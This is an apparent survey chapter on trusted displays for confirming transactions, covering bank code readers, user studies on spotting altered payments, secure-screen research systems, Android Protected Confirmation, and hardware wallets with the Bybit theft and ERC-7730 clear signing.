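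The display had another weakness, which better wiring would not have fixed. When the customer confirmed a payment, it showed the number of transfers and the total amount but not the payee, so malware could have redirected 100 euros from Alice to Mallory without changing the text on the display. Two Swedish banks used their readers' displays even less. Handelsbanken's showed only a progress bar while the customer entered her PIN, and SEB did not use its display at all.

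The German Volksbank used an optical link instead of a USB cable. Its website shows a flickering bar code, which the customer's reader picks up through optical sensors. The reader displays the payment and produces a code, which she types into the laptop. Data can flow only from the laptop to the reader, so malware can't collect the code until she types it. The optical link causes some inconvenience. Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch (2017) found in *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* that transmissions to readers of this general type, known in Germany as chipTAN, often failed.

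### Whether customers notice a changed payment

All these schemes rely on the customer to notice when the details are wrong. *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) tested this with a simulated online bank at Queensland University of Technology. Acting as customers, 92 participants completed an average of 7.4 payments each, which they confirmed with codes from text messages. In some payments, the account number in the message differed from the one the participant had been given.

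When only one of the eight digits was different, 61 percent of the attacks succeeded. When about half were different, 21 percent still succeeded, even though users had the correct information in front of them. (The university's press release, innovations-report's *Human error puts online banking security at risk*, gives the larger change as five or more digits.) The 21 percent figure is more relevant to real theft, because a criminal can rarely get an account whose number is one digit away from Alice's.

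In later experiments, which were smaller or less controlled, participants also missed many alterations. Kiljan (2017), in *Exploring, Expanding and Evaluating Usable Security in Online Banking*, had ten Dutch students confirm payments at a simulated bank over six days. An email stood in for the secure channel. The software changed one digit of the payee's IBAN, the international account number, in about half of the payments. Dutch IBANs have 18 characters. *Towards a virtual bank for evaluating security aspects* (Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen, 2016) gives the example of a number ending in 2559 that became 2259. The students approved 10 of the 33 altered payments, or 30 percent, and never refused an unaltered one.

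Kiljan also recorded how long the students took. The fastest student to catch an alteration needed 51 seconds. Two of the ten mistaken approvals took 14 and 22 seconds, so those students probably did not compare the numbers. The other eight took at least 46 seconds, which suggests that those students looked but missed the wrong digit.

The students' miss rate was half that found by AlZomai and colleagues for the same kind of change, but their situation was unusually favourable. They were told to compare the details carefully and refuse any payment that differed, and about half the payments they saw were altered. Those who had caught one attack seemed to be more careful afterwards. A real customer may confirm hundreds of payments without seeing a false one, and so has less and less reason to check.

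Alhanahnah and Chadwick simulated two USB devices on a web page, one with a display like Johnson's and one that also read the account number and amount aloud. Ten master's students made five payments with each device, and one payment in each set had a single wrong digit. Seven students missed the error with the display alone, and four missed it when they also heard the details. Everyone used the silent device first, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

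A larger trial with paid internet users assigned each person to one device. The changes to the account number ranged from a single digit to much of the number. Only 12 percent of those with the silent device and 33 percent of those with the speaking one noticed the change. These rates are weak evidence about bank customers, because Alhanahnah and Chadwick discarded all but 413 of 2,249 submissions, and they believe that many of the remaining participants approved everything to get paid quickly. The comparison between the devices is more informative, since hurried people used both.

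In Germany, Rötting and colleagues found that 28 percent of their participants used a confirmation code without checking either the amount or the IBAN.

Careful checking can also fail if the customer compares the payment details with a source that malware has altered. In Kiljan's experiment, the web page still showed the payment that the student had entered, so comparing it with the email exposed the change. Real malware can put Mallory's account number on the confirmation page as well. The laptop and the phone then show the same number, and the customer can detect the fraud only from the invoice or from memory.

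### Replacing the comparison

Alzomai and colleagues proposed having the phone compare the numbers. The customer photographs the payment on the laptop's screen, and an app reads the photograph and checks it against the bank's text message. In a trial with 12 people, the app read 49 of 60 photographs correctly. But if the malware displays Mallory's account number when the customer takes the photograph, the app reports a match, so she still has to check the screen herself. *IntegriScreen* (2020) describes a phone that monitors the form while the customer fills it in. In a small study with 56 simulated attacks, one participant failed to correct a value that changed just before submission.

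The customer can instead enter the payment on the trusted device herself, a principle Kiljan calls "What You Enter Is What You Sign". With the German Sm@rt TAN-plus reader, she retypes some or all of the payment details, and her bank card computes a code from them. If the laptop has sent the bank a different payment, the code does not match and the bank rejects the payment. A customer who mistypes a digit only has to start again, whereas one who overlooks a changed digit on a ZTIC loses her money. Alhanahnah and Chadwick preferred the Sm@rt TAN-plus reader to their own speaking device for that reason.

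A reader protects the customer only if she knows what she is typing into it. Blom and colleagues describe how malware can defeat readers that take a short number from the customer. The infected page asks her to enter a "random" number, which is in fact the last eight digits of the attacker's account number. She types it because the bank's site often asks for random numbers. A reader that labels each field "amount" or "payee's account" makes this attack harder, though the page can still show a false explanation for the label.

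With the hTAN device, which Alhanahnah and Chadwick also review, the customer types on the laptop's keyboard, but the laptop shows only asterisks and the text appears on the device, so she has to look at the trusted display to see what she is typing. Banks can also ask customers to confirm fewer payments. *Secure confirmation of sensitive transaction data in modern Internet banking services* (Weigold and Hiltgen, 2011) combines a trusted device with lists of approved payees, so that the customer confirms only selected payments. A request that appears once a month, for a new payee, is more likely to get her attention than one that follows every rent payment.

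### The European rule on dynamic linking

The European Union made the link between code and payment a legal requirement in its second payment services directive of 2015, and a regulation of 2018 set out the details. Under this requirement, known as dynamic linking, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and a change to either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues used dynamic linking as their template.

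The rule's two parts, the binding and the display, protect against changes made at different times. The binding stops malware that changes an order after the customer has approved it, which the codes in the German banks' pictures could not do. If the malware changes the order before the bank creates the code, the code is correctly tied to the 10,000-euro payment to Mallory. The customer can then catch the change only if she reads the display and malware does not control it.

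The wording on the display matters too. In *Banks vs. phishing*, the German technology publisher heise asks how an average customer is supposed to know what "2FA customer authentication" means on the screen of her code generator. It also calls for banks to compare the account number with the payee's name, which the EU has begun to require. The examples with Alice and Mallory make the customer's task look too easy, since real devices often show an account number, and a wrong digit is much harder to spot than a wrong name.

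Dynamic linking suits bank payments because two short fields contain nearly everything a thief needs to change. Both fit on one small display, and the customer usually knows the correct values already or can find them on the invoice. By comparison, a 20,000-character report would take 295 screens on the ABN-AMRO reader.

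## Trusted areas on an untrusted screen, 2009 to 2023

The ABN-AMRO reader could show 68 characters at a time, while the laptop next to it could show a whole page. Between 2009 and 2023, several research groups tried to make part of that larger screen trustworthy even though malware might control the rest of the machine. They had to keep the malware from drawing in the trusted area. They also had to help the user recognise this area, because malware can draw a perfect copy of it elsewhere on the screen.

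### Colours that malware has to guess

Many phones have ARM processors with a feature called TrustZone. It divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs Android, and a secure world, which runs security-critical code (Amiri Sani, 2017, *SchrodinText*). Android can't read or change the secure world's memory.

A designer could run a trusted display entirely in the secure world, but would then have to move the drivers there too. Drivers are the programs that operate the screen and the touch sensor. They are long and differ from one phone model to the next, so they would make the trusted computing base much larger. In *TrustUI* (2014), Wenhao Li and colleagues (not the group that broke the banks' pictures) avoided this by splitting each driver in two. The back end, which operates the hardware, stays in Android, and a small front end in the secure world sends it requests. A payment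 to Alice would go as follows:

1. Code in the secure world picks a random text colour and a random background colour. It uses them to draw "pay 100 to Alice" in a protected frame buffer, a block of memory that holds a picture for the screen and that Android can't access.
2. The front end asks Android's half of the driver to put this picture on the screen.
3. The secure code sets indicator lights on the phone, which Android can't control, to the same two colours.
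4. After a short time, it picks new colours and changes the picture and the lights together.
5. The customer checks that the screen keeps matching the lights, reads the payment and confirms it.

TrustUI needs the colours because of step 2. Malware in Android can't alter the protected picture, but it can lay another one on top. If the secure code is showing "pay 10,000 to Mallory", the malware can cover this with "pay 100 to Alice". But it has to choose the colours of its picture without knowing what the lights show.

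Suppose the customer can tell $c$ colours apart and the secure code picks one of them at random $k$ times, counting the first. Malware that guesses blindly matches every one with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^k.$$

For illustration, using numbers that do not come from TrustUI, malware has a 1 in 512 chance of guessing three random picks from eight colours. If the text and the background each take a random colour, and the two must differ, there are 8 × 7 = 56 combinations and the chance falls to 1 in 175,616. The customer's eyesight and patience matter as much as the number of colours. If she checks only one colour, once, the malware succeeds one time in eight.

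Like the secret positions on Naor and Pinkas's transparency, the colours work no matter how well the malware can draw. They fail if it can detect the lights, for instance through a nearby camera.

Matching colours are good evidence that the secure code drew the text the customer is reading. They don't show that Alice is the right payee or that the whole text is visible. If Android's half of the driver can still shift or crop the picture, it could push the last zero of "10,000" off the edge without access to the colours. A border around the text would make this easier to notice.

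Li and colleagues built a prototype but did not test whether people compare the colours. People have to do this as well as read the payment, and many participants in the banking experiments already read the payment badly.

### Shuffled keys and hidden text

TrustUI also leaves part of the touchscreen driver in Android, so malware can detect where the customer touches the screen. To keep her password secret, the secure code displays a keyboard that begins with a random key, so malware can detect that she touched the third key, for example, but not which character was there.

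If a PIN pad shows the ten digits in their usual order from a random starting digit, how much it hides depends on how often that starting digit changes. If it stays the same for a whole four-digit PIN, the positions of the touches reveal the distances between the digits, and only ten PINs fit. On a fully shuffled pad that stays the same for the whole PIN, touches on four different keys would fit 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 PINs. With a new random starting digit before every touch, all 10,000 PINs remain possible.

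The Trezor One, an early hardware wallet, splits a shuffled PIN pad between its own screen and a laptop's. The wallet shows the digits 1 to 9 in random order in a square grid, and the laptop shows the same grid with blank buttons. The owner finds each digit of her PIN on the wallet and clicks the button in the same position on the laptop. Like the workstation in Jim Saxe's 1990 scheme, the laptop can record only movements that can't be interpreted without the other display.

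These keyboards keep what a person enters secret. But malware can still submit a payment to Mallory after she enters her PIN, even if it never obtains the PIN.

But random positions can make it harder for malware to fake the customer's approval. Touches reach TrustUI through Android, so malware can report a touch that never happened. If the OK button appears in one of twelve places on a picture the malware can't see, a single fake touch has a 1 in 12 chance of hitting it. If the customer has to copy four random digits from the protected picture, the malware's chance falls to 1 in 10,000.

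Amiri Sani's SchrodinText hides text that a phone displays, such as a login code or a private message. The app's server encrypts the text with a key that it shares with a monitor, a small trusted program that has more control over the phone than Android does. But drawing text well takes a lot of software. Amiri Sani counted about half a million lines in the parts of Android's graphics system that he could identify, and he wanted to keep them out of the monitor. His solution was to have Android draw the text without knowing what it says:

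1. Android draws all 95 printable characters in the chosen font, size and colour, and gives the monitor the whole set.
2. It works out where each character should go. It needs only the length of the text for this, because every character in the font has the same width.
3. The monitor decrypts the text and copies the right character into each position, in a version of the frame buffer that the display can read but Android can't.

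A screenshot of the page shows everything except the protected text. The line breaks also reveal nothing about the text, because Android reserves the last place in every line and the monitor puts a hyphen there if the line ends in the middle of a word. SchrodinText added about 30 milliseconds to the drawing time for 20 characters and 270 for 1,000. With 1,000 characters on the screen, scrolling slowed to about five frames per second.

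Amiri Sani states that his design does not protect the text's integrity. Malware can replace one encrypted message with another, and the monitor can't identify which app a message belongs to. Because Android supplies the set of characters, malware could also draw a 7 where the set should contain a 1, and the reader would then see a 7 in place of every 1 in the text. SchrodinText therefore keeps the text confidential but doesn't ensure that it is authentic, so it doesn't help the reader check a payment.

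### Trusted code on a laptop

Laptops with Intel or AMD processors had no equivalent of TrustZone's protected link between trusted code and the screen. Zhou and colleagues (2012) built one with a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls its access to hardware. Their hypervisor gives one trusted application sole use of the keyboard and screen, locking out the operating system until the application finishes. It needed about 16,000 lines of trusted code. Malware could imitate the application, so the user can't tell from the screen whether the hypervisor is in control. She checks with a simple handheld device that requests attestation from the laptop, meaning signed evidence of which software it is running.

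Dhar, Ulqinaku and colleagues (2020) objected in *PROTECTION* that hypervisors are hard to install. Hypervisors with mathematical proofs of correctness offer few functions, and one with enough for ordinary users may be as large as an operating system.

*Fidelius*, by Eskandarian, Cogan and colleagues (2018), avoids a hypervisor by using an enclave, a part of the processor's memory that the operating system can't read. It protects data that people type into web forms, such as card numbers. A small adapter between the keyboard and the laptop encrypts keystrokes for the enclave. Another adapter, between the laptop and the monitor, draws the protected fields over the laptop's picture. Malware on the laptop can't read the keystrokes or the finished picture.

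Most of the web page still comes from the untrusted browser, so malware can swap the labels "username" and "password" and get the user to type her password into the wrong field. Fidelius therefore reserves a strip at the bottom of the screen to show the names of the website and the field she is filling in. A light on each adapter shows whether protection is on. Malware could try to turn protection off for a single keystroke, too briefly for anyone to notice the light change, so the adapters delay every switch back to normal typing.

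The user has to watch both lights and read the strip for each field. Eskandarian and colleagues acknowledge research showing that people often ignore such indicators, and leave designing a better interface to future work.

The part of Fidelius that runs in the enclave has 8,450 lines of code, compared with 18.8 million in the Chrome browser. The user must also trust the software on the adapters, which is not included in this count. On a login form, a character took 201.8 milliseconds to appear after a key press, not counting the time to send data between the enclave and the adapters. The display caused nearly all of this delay. Without the display, Fidelius handled a keystroke in 10.59 milliseconds. Bumpy, a 2009 system that protected typing but had no trusted display, took 141 milliseconds on older hardware.

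The delay grew linearly with the protected area, from about 196 milliseconds for a small field to 227 for two wide ones with ten times as many pixels. At that rate, protecting the prototype's whole 1,280-by-720-pixel screen would take a little over half a second per update. That delay would annoy someone typing but hardly matter to someone reading a page.

### Why input and output need protection together

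Several earlier designs protected what the user typed and left the screen to the host. IntegriKey, for example, is a device that signs the keystrokes from a keyboard so that a server can compare them with what the browser submits. In the slides for their talk, Dhar and colleagues show how malware can defeat it on a web page that controls an insulin pump:

1. The user types 177, but the malware shows only 17.
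2. She assumes that a key did not register and types another 7.
3. The screen now shows 177, while the device has recorded and signed 1777.

The server receives 1777 from both the device and the browser, so it detects no mismatch. Every keystroke came from the user, but the false display led her to type the wrong dose.

Dhar and colleagues state the argument in general terms. Let $m$ be the form that the server sends and $i$ the correct input for it. If the host shows the user a different form $m'$, she responds to $m'$, and her input $i'$ may be wrong for $m$. A system that protects only the input will still deliver $i'$ unaltered.

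They also found weaknesses in Fidelius, which protects the typed text on the screen but not the rest of the page. Malware can change a label on the insulin form from milligrams per decilitre to milligrams per cubic centimetre. If the user converts her figure to the new unit, the pump will still read it in the old unit, and the value will be wrong by a factor of 100. Fidelius could show the unit in its strip, but the user would then have even more to check.

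Fidelius does not protect the mouse either. After the user types the first two digits of 177, malware can click the form's submit button, and the pump receives 17. Dhar and colleagues conclude that a system has to protect the output and every means of input at once.

ProtectIOn uses a separate box connected to the keyboard, the mouse and the monitor. The server sends the box a signed description of the whole form, including its labels and buttons, through the user's laptop, which can't alter the description without invalidating the signature. The box draws the form over the laptop's picture and handles all typing and clicking on it. It then signs the user's input and sends it to the server through the laptop. The user has to trust the server and the box, but not the laptop.

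Malware still controls the rest of the screen and can print misleading instructions next to the form, such as "Put 1 in front of all inputs", an example from the slides. ProtectIOn therefore darkens everything outside the form when the mouse pointer moves onto the form. For integrity, the user does not have to check any lights or compare anything. If she also wants to keep her input secret, she has to press an attention key or look for a secret image, because a fake form could collect what she types.

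The prototype delayed the picture by 21.67 milliseconds, about a tenth of Fidelius's delay, and located the mouse pointer correctly 99.7 percent of the time. Keystrokes and mouse movements took less than a third of a millisecond.

*Using Context and Interactions to Verify User-Intended Network Requests*, by Shuang, Wong and Lie (2020), describes an attack called context hiding, in which malware leaves a genuine payment form on the screen but replaces the page around it with an appeal for donations. Alice fills in the protected form, believing that she is giving to charity, and the money goes to Mallory. Shuang and colleagues argue that this works against both Fidelius and ProtectIOn. ProtectIOn would darken the appeal only when Alice moved the pointer onto the form, after she had read it. Her best protection would be a payee's name inside the form, in words she could understand.

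### Checking the whole page

A system can avoid dividing the screen into trusted and untrusted areas by checking everything on the page. In *IntegriScreen*, a phone does this through its camera. The server sends the phone a description of the form, and the phone checks the position and text of every label. The phone also reads the values as the user types them and sends them to the server, which accepts the form only if the laptop submits the same values. The user has to trust the phone and the server.

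Malware could change a value on the screen so that the phone also reads the false one. IntegriScreen therefore lets only one field change at a time, and the laptop has to mark that field with a coloured border. The border must stay for at least 300 milliseconds after a change, and for two seconds in all. These rules leave the user responsible for the field she is working on. She also has to set up the phone with its camera facing the screen, respond to the phone's warnings and press a submit button on the phone.

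In automated tests, IntegriScreen caught 91 of 92 changes to a field other than the active one, and all 100 changes that malware made while the page was loading. In the second test, it also raised false alarms for 10 of 700 unaltered items. It correctly checked 98 of 100 unaltered forms within five seconds on the best of three phones, and 82 on the oldest.

The 15 participants in the user study did not know that the laptop would attack them. Together, the phone and the participants stopped 51 of the 56 attacks. The most successful attack changed three characters of an account number while the participant was copying it from a sheet or another screen. The phone can't distinguish such a change from normal typing, and three participants missed it. This 20 percent failure rate is similar to the rates in the banking experiments, although these participants were looking at the number as they typed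 it.

*vWitness* (Shuang, Zhao and Lie, 2023) moves the observer inside the laptop. A hypervisor runs the ordinary operating system in one compartment and vWitness in another. From there, vWitness takes screenshots that malware can neither see nor prevent, and compares them with the server's description of the page. This catches attacks that change only the wording, such as changing a ballot's title from "Strike Mandate Vote" to "Cancel Strike Vote" so that a union member who opposes the strike is tricked into voting for it.

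Browsers draw the same page slightly differently, so vWitness can't simply compare pixels. It uses two neural networks, one for characters and one for images, to determine whether a difference is harmless. The browser reports what the user has entered, and vWitness checks that these values appear on the screen. If everything matches, vWitness signs the form for the server. The trusted computing base consists of the hypervisor, vWitness with its neural networks, and the server.

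vWitness accepts changes at the text cursor, so the user has to notice if the value she is typing looks wrong. It also checks that the keyboard or mouse was active at the time, so malware can't fill in a form while she is away. If malware submits the form too early, the page has to change visibly, and she has to notice and contact the server's operator.

vWitness waits a random time of up to half a second before each screenshot, to make it difficult for malware to show a false page between them. Shuang and colleagues rely on research suggesting that people may not perceive a picture that appears for less than half a second. That assumption seems optimistic for short words, which people can often read in a tenth of a second. A flash that short would escape the screenshots 64 percent of the time, but malware that needed ten well-separated flashes to mislead the user would escape only about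 once in 87 attempts.

vWitness was correct in 99.97 percent of its checks and added an average of 197 milliseconds to a whole session with a graphics processor, or 230 without one. The 2020 version, which read the page with ordinary text recognition, had reached 98.2 percent on 119 web pages. These figures are for accuracy on ordinary pages and interactions. A skilled attacker can search for small changes to a picture that fool a neural network, and vWitness's character network is more vulnerable to these. Against several such attacks, a standard network for recognising digits was right only 13 percent of the time on average. Shuang and colleagues made theirs about five times as robust, which still leaves a substantial error rate. They point out that an attacker usually has to alter several characters, but changing 100 to 700 takes only one.

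The server also needs a description, in advance, of what the page should look like. vWitness therefore can't check videos or advertisements from other companies, and it can't verify an uploaded file unless the page shows a digest of it. A bank can describe its payment form in advance, but for a report that an AI agent has just written, some trusted machine would first have to supply the correct text.

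### Android Protected Confirmation

Google built a trusted display into Android 9 in 2018. Android Protected Confirmation shows a short message on a screen that the secure world controls, and then signs that message. According to Android's *Protected Confirmation*, the result is reliable even if malware has taken over Android's kernel, the core of the operating system. Nok Nok's *Android Protected Confirmation and FIDO* (2018) describes the main steps, which for a bank payment would be:

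1. The banking app creates a signing key in the phone's protected key store. It sends the bank an attestation certificate, which shows that the key can sign only messages confirmed in this way.
2. When the customer orders a payment, the app asks the secure world to display "pay 100 to Alice".
3. She reads the message and presses the power button twice.
4. The key signs the message that was on the screen, and the app sends it to the bank with the signature.

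Like dynamic linking, this protects against changes made before or after the customer approves, provided the bank executes the payment described in the signed message and ignores any other version the app sends.

Malware can imitate this design's confirmation screen, but pressing the button on the imitation produces no signature, so the design does not need coloured lights to expose a fake screen, as TrustUI does. This protects only the approval, so a fake screen can still trick someone into revealing a secret. Android's developer guide warns that the feature does not provide a confidential channel.

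Fake screens can also lead the customer to approve the genuine one without reading it. Shuang and colleagues describe such an attack on VButton, an earlier TrustZone design with a secure confirmation window. Malware shows a series of fake windows until the user clicks "yes" without reading, and then lets the real one appear. Protected Confirmation's double press prevents some accidents, but a customer who has dismissed five imitations may press twice out of habit. The phone should not accept an approval until the customer has had time to read the message, as Gobioff and colleagues required of their smart card in 1996.

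The insulin pump's settings do not all fit on one screen. Dhar and colleagues drew a Protected Confirmation screen for them. It lists a heart rate of 75, 177 units of insulin, a basal rate of 0.025 units per hour, and limits of 60 and 105 milligrams per decilitre, and ends with "And more ……". If the signature covers only the visible lines, malware can change the remaining settings. If it covers all the settings, the user approves values that she hasn't seen. The device could avoid both problems by showing the settings on several screens and accepting approval only after the last, as the ABN-AMRO reader should have done, but the user would have more to read and more reason to skip it.

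Few phones and apps used Protected Confirmation. In *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, Shaquille Johnson, an Android developer, gives two reasons for advising developers to stop using it. App developers had not adopted it, and phone makers found it expensive to maintain. Each maker needed a substantial amount of screen code in the secure world, written for its own devices, with no common version to share. Li and colleagues had split TrustUI's drivers to avoid this kind of burden, but had to ask the customer to compare colours.

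In *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, Bires withdrew Johnson's change because it had mistakenly deprecated only part of the feature. He did not dispute the reasons for the deprecation.

The deprecation notice, which the e Foundation keeps in its copy of Android's code, recommends as a "partial replacement" keys that work only after the owner identifies herself, for instance with a fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that she was present, but as with a passkey, no trusted screen shows her what the key signs. This weakness affects anyone who uses a phone to confirm payments or approve an AI agent's actions.

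## Hardware wallets and the Bybit theft, 2014 to 2026

A hardware wallet has the trusted screen that a passkey lacks. The Trezor One went on sale in 2014. Like later models from Trezor, Ledger and other makers, it holds a secret key for cryptocurrency and has a small screen and either buttons or a touchscreen. Ledger Donjon's *Threat Model* requires trusted inputs as well as a trusted display, as Dhar and colleagues did. Breckenridge and colleagues note that on the Ledger Stax and Flex, the chip that holds the key also controls the touchscreen.

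A payment to Alice works much as it does with a bank's card reader. The wallet shows Alice's address, the amount and the fee, and signs them when the owner confirms. The laptop then forwards the signed payment to the blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. No bank can reverse the payment.

For a simple transfer this is enough if the owner reads the screen, because those few fields contain everything she needs to check. But an address on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has 40 characters, and *EthClipper* (Ivanov and Yan, 2021) reports, based on informal conversations, that most users check only the first and last few, or none.

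Ethereum also runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold, lend or exchange money. To use one, a wallet's owner signs a call, which consists of the contract's address and bytes that encode a function and its inputs. The bytes don't indicate what the inputs mean. In an example from Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today*, the input 800000000 stands for 800 USDC, a digital dollar counted in millionths, and 1715157000 is a deadline in May 2024. A wallet without information about the contract can show only the bytes or a digest of them.

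The laptop shows a readable description that malware can falsify. Trezor's *Clear Signing* describes owners who approve a transaction because of that description while the wallet's own screen shows a digest or the words "Data Present", a practice called blind signing. Ledger lets developers write a separate program for its wallets to decode a particular contract, but in June 2025 Trail of Bits counted fewer than 200 Ledger programs, many of them not for contracts.

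### What the Bybit signers saw

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. It was then the largest theft in the industry's history, as Fortune (2025) reported the same day.

Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, a store for reserves. The wallet was a smart contract built with software from the company Safe, and it released money only if at least three people signed. The signers reviewed each transaction on Safe's web page and then signed it with their own wallets. That day they meant to make a routine transfer to a wallet that Bybit used for daily business.

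The thieves had altered the web page. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the page's code. The page showed the intended transfer but sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet. After the signer approved it, the page put the original details back, so the next signer also saw the expected transfer. Requiring three signatures did not help, because all three people relied on the same page.

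The table compares the altered transaction with an ordinary transfer that Rivas and colleagues give as an example. Ether is Ethereum's own currency.

| Field | Ordinary transfer | What the signers' wallets received |
|---|---|---|
| to | the receiving wallet | the thieves' contract |
| value | 60,000 ether | 0 |
| data | empty | 68 bytes beginning `a9059cbb` |
| operation | 0 | 1 |

The operation field mattered most. If it is 0, the cold wallet calls another contract, which can change only its own data. If it is 1, the call is a delegatecall, in which the cold wallet runs the other contract's code as its own, so that code can change the cold wallet's data. The thieves' code overwrote the record of which program controlled the cold wallet. Their program then controlled the wallet and sent them 401,347 ether and several other currencies.

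They had also disguised the call. The bytes `a9059cbb` stand for a function named "transfer", which normally sends tokens to someone. The thieves' contract had a function with the same name and input types, but it made the fatal change instead. The security firm CertiK points out that the data therefore looked like a simple transfer, not an upgrade of the wallet's program.

Rivas and colleagues recreated the screens that different wallets would have shown, but did not establish which of these wallets the signers had used. MetaMask, a wallet program that runs in a browser, and the Trezor Model T, a hardware wallet, both support EIP-712, a standard for signing data as a set of named fields. Both would have shown the operation only as "1" and the data as a long string of characters. EIP-712 has no way to indicate that the data field contains another call, which the wallet would also have to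 decode. Signers using a hardware wallet without EIP-712 support would have had to sign blind.

On the better screens, someone who knew Safe's software well could have noticed a problem. Bybit usually moved ether out of this wallet, so the value should have been a large number, not 0. The "1", which indicated a delegatecall, was a weaker clue because Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall on 14 January to move another token.

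Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. According to CertiK, he said in a livestream two hours after the theft that Safe's page had shown the correct address and data, and that he had not verified the data on his Ledger before signing. Blockworks instead reports that he had not fully verified it.

### From raw data to labelled fields

Clear signing means showing the decoded meaning of a transaction on the trusted display. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common format that lets developers describe a contract once for all wallets. A description file lists the addresses of the contracts it covers, gives facts such as the contract owner's name, and specifies how to display each function and its inputs.

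Suppose the owner sends Alice 100 USDT, another digital dollar. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* explains the file for this currency line by line. The wallet receives a call of 68 bytes, or 136 characters, and decodes it as follows:

1. It checks that the call goes to a contract address listed in the file. If not, it must not use the file.
2. It computes a digest of the text `transfer(address,uint256)`, which comes from the file. The first four bytes are `a9059cbb`, and they match the start of the call.
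3. It applies the file's rules to the function and its inputs.

| Part of the raw data | Rule in the file | Wallet's screen |
|---|---|---|
| `a9059cbb` | label this function "Send" | Send |
| 56 zeros, then `05f5e100` (100,000,000) | show as a token amount, with six decimals | Amount: 100 USDT |
| 24 zeros, then Alice's 40-character address | replace with a name if a trusted source has one | To: Alice |

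A wallet must check the contract's address as well as the function. The Bybit thieves' call began with the same four bytes as an ordinary token transfer, so a wallet that checked only the function would have labelled it "Send".

### Calls inside calls

At Bybit, the call to the thieves' contract was inside a Safe transaction. To decode such a transaction fully, a wallet needs one file for Safe and another for the inner contract. If it lacks the second file or can't handle nested calls, the standard allows it to show a digest of the inner call, and a trusted name for the contract if there is one. Castillo and colleagues expect hardware wallets in particular to handle nested calls only with restrictions at first.

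This limits what clear signing could have done for Bybit. Safe now has description files, which can replace numbers with words, so a wallet could show "delegatecall" instead of "1". But the thieves would not have published an honest file for their contract. The research firm Four Pillars argues that a hardware wallet could have blocked the attack if its screen had stated that the transaction replaced the contract's logic. However, a description file only labels functions and inputs, and the wallet does not work out from it what the code will do. More realistically, the signers would have seen a delegatecall to an unknown contract, with a digest below it. This would have been a much better warning than a bare "1", at least for people who know what a delegatecall is.

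Even a fully decoded payment may not name its final recipient. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies USDC payments that AI agents make through an intermediary. It proves that if only a chosen intermediary may submit the payment, and the merchant has an ordinary account with no program attached, the signed recipient must be a separate forwarding contract. A wallet that decodes the signed fields correctly will then show the forwarding contract instead of the merchant.

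### Who vouches for the labels

A hardware wallet with the right file decodes the actual bytes of a transaction, so malware on the laptop can't make a payment to Mallory look like one to Alice. But the file's labels come from outside the wallet. If the file labelled an unlimited permission to spend as "Claim reward", the trusted display would show the owner that false label.

Castillo and colleagues expect a contract's developers to write its file, since they know the contract best. Ledger originally ran the registry, a public collection of these files, and its security team reviewed each one. The Ethereum Foundation took over as steward on 12 May 2026, as Bruikman announced in *Clear Signing* (2026). Anyone can submit a file. According to Ledger's developer guide, each submission goes through automated checks and then a review by the registry's maintainers. Common reasons for rejection include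 misleading labels and contract addresses that don't belong to the project.

Sourcify stresses that being in the registry does not make a file safe. Clear Signing's *Implement ERC-7730*, a guide for wallet makers, says that the registry can contain malicious entries "by design" and leaves it to wallets to filter them out. Under a companion standard, ERC-8176, auditors can sign statements that a file faithfully describes its contract, and each wallet maker decides which auditors to trust. The security firm Cyfrin published the first statements. Four Pillars doubts that volunteers can keep up as the number of files grows, because auditors have no specific reward for this work.

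An auditor can later revoke a statement, and a wallet that requires one will then stop using the file. In the standard's discussion thread, *EIP-7730*, Alex Forshtat argued that revocation is not always enough and proposed a separate status for entries removed as malicious, so that wallets could tell a dangerous contract from one that only lacks a valid file.

Names and currency symbols come from other sources. A worthless token can have the symbol USDT, and a compromised name service can attach Alice's name to Mallory's address. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommend showing the full address alongside the name, but users then have to check the 40 characters that many people skip.

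All of this adds to the trusted computing base, which now includes the description file, the auditors, the sources of names and the wallet's decoding software. The decoding software can have flaws. Trezor fixed one, reported in May 2026, that could have let a malicious computer add its own data to a currency exchange while the wallet showed a normal confirmation.

### How far clear signing had spread by late 2026

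By late 2026, owners of recent Ledger and Trezor wallets could use clear signing with many popular services, but ERC-7730 was still a draft and most contracts had no ERC-7730 file. Four Pillars counted 346 files from 44 projects on 7 May 2026, which covered a small fraction of the contracts in active use. Trezor introduced clear signing in 2026 on four models, not including the Trezor One.

Without a file, both makers' wallets fall back to blind signing. Trezor tells owners that it is normal to see both decoded and undecoded screens in one session. This makes an undecoded screen a weaker warning, because an owner who often approves digests for harmless contracts has little reason to stop when a harmful one produces the same kind of screen.

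### Whether people catch more with readable screens

No published trial appears to have tested whether people catch more false transactions with ERC-7730 on a hardware wallet. The closest experiment is by Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*. They asked 128 cryptocurrency users whether they would sign six requests in a simulated MetaMask wallet. One group saw the usual screen, and the other also saw a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk label. Five of the six requests show the pattern:

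| Request | Signed with the usual screen | Signed with explanation and risk label |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Exchange tokens | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Give unlimited permission to spend | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | 32.7% | 17.7% |

Qin and Duan scored 84.2 percent of decisions as correct with the explanations and 67.9 percent without them. People with the explanations accepted more of the harmless requests and refused more of the dangerous ones. They also became warier of the token exchange, which the experimenters had classed as medium risk.

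The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from decoding the data. The risk labels almost gave participants the answer, and participants mentioned the labels more often than anything else. Qin and Duan report two groups of 64, but the percentages fit groups of 52 and 51.

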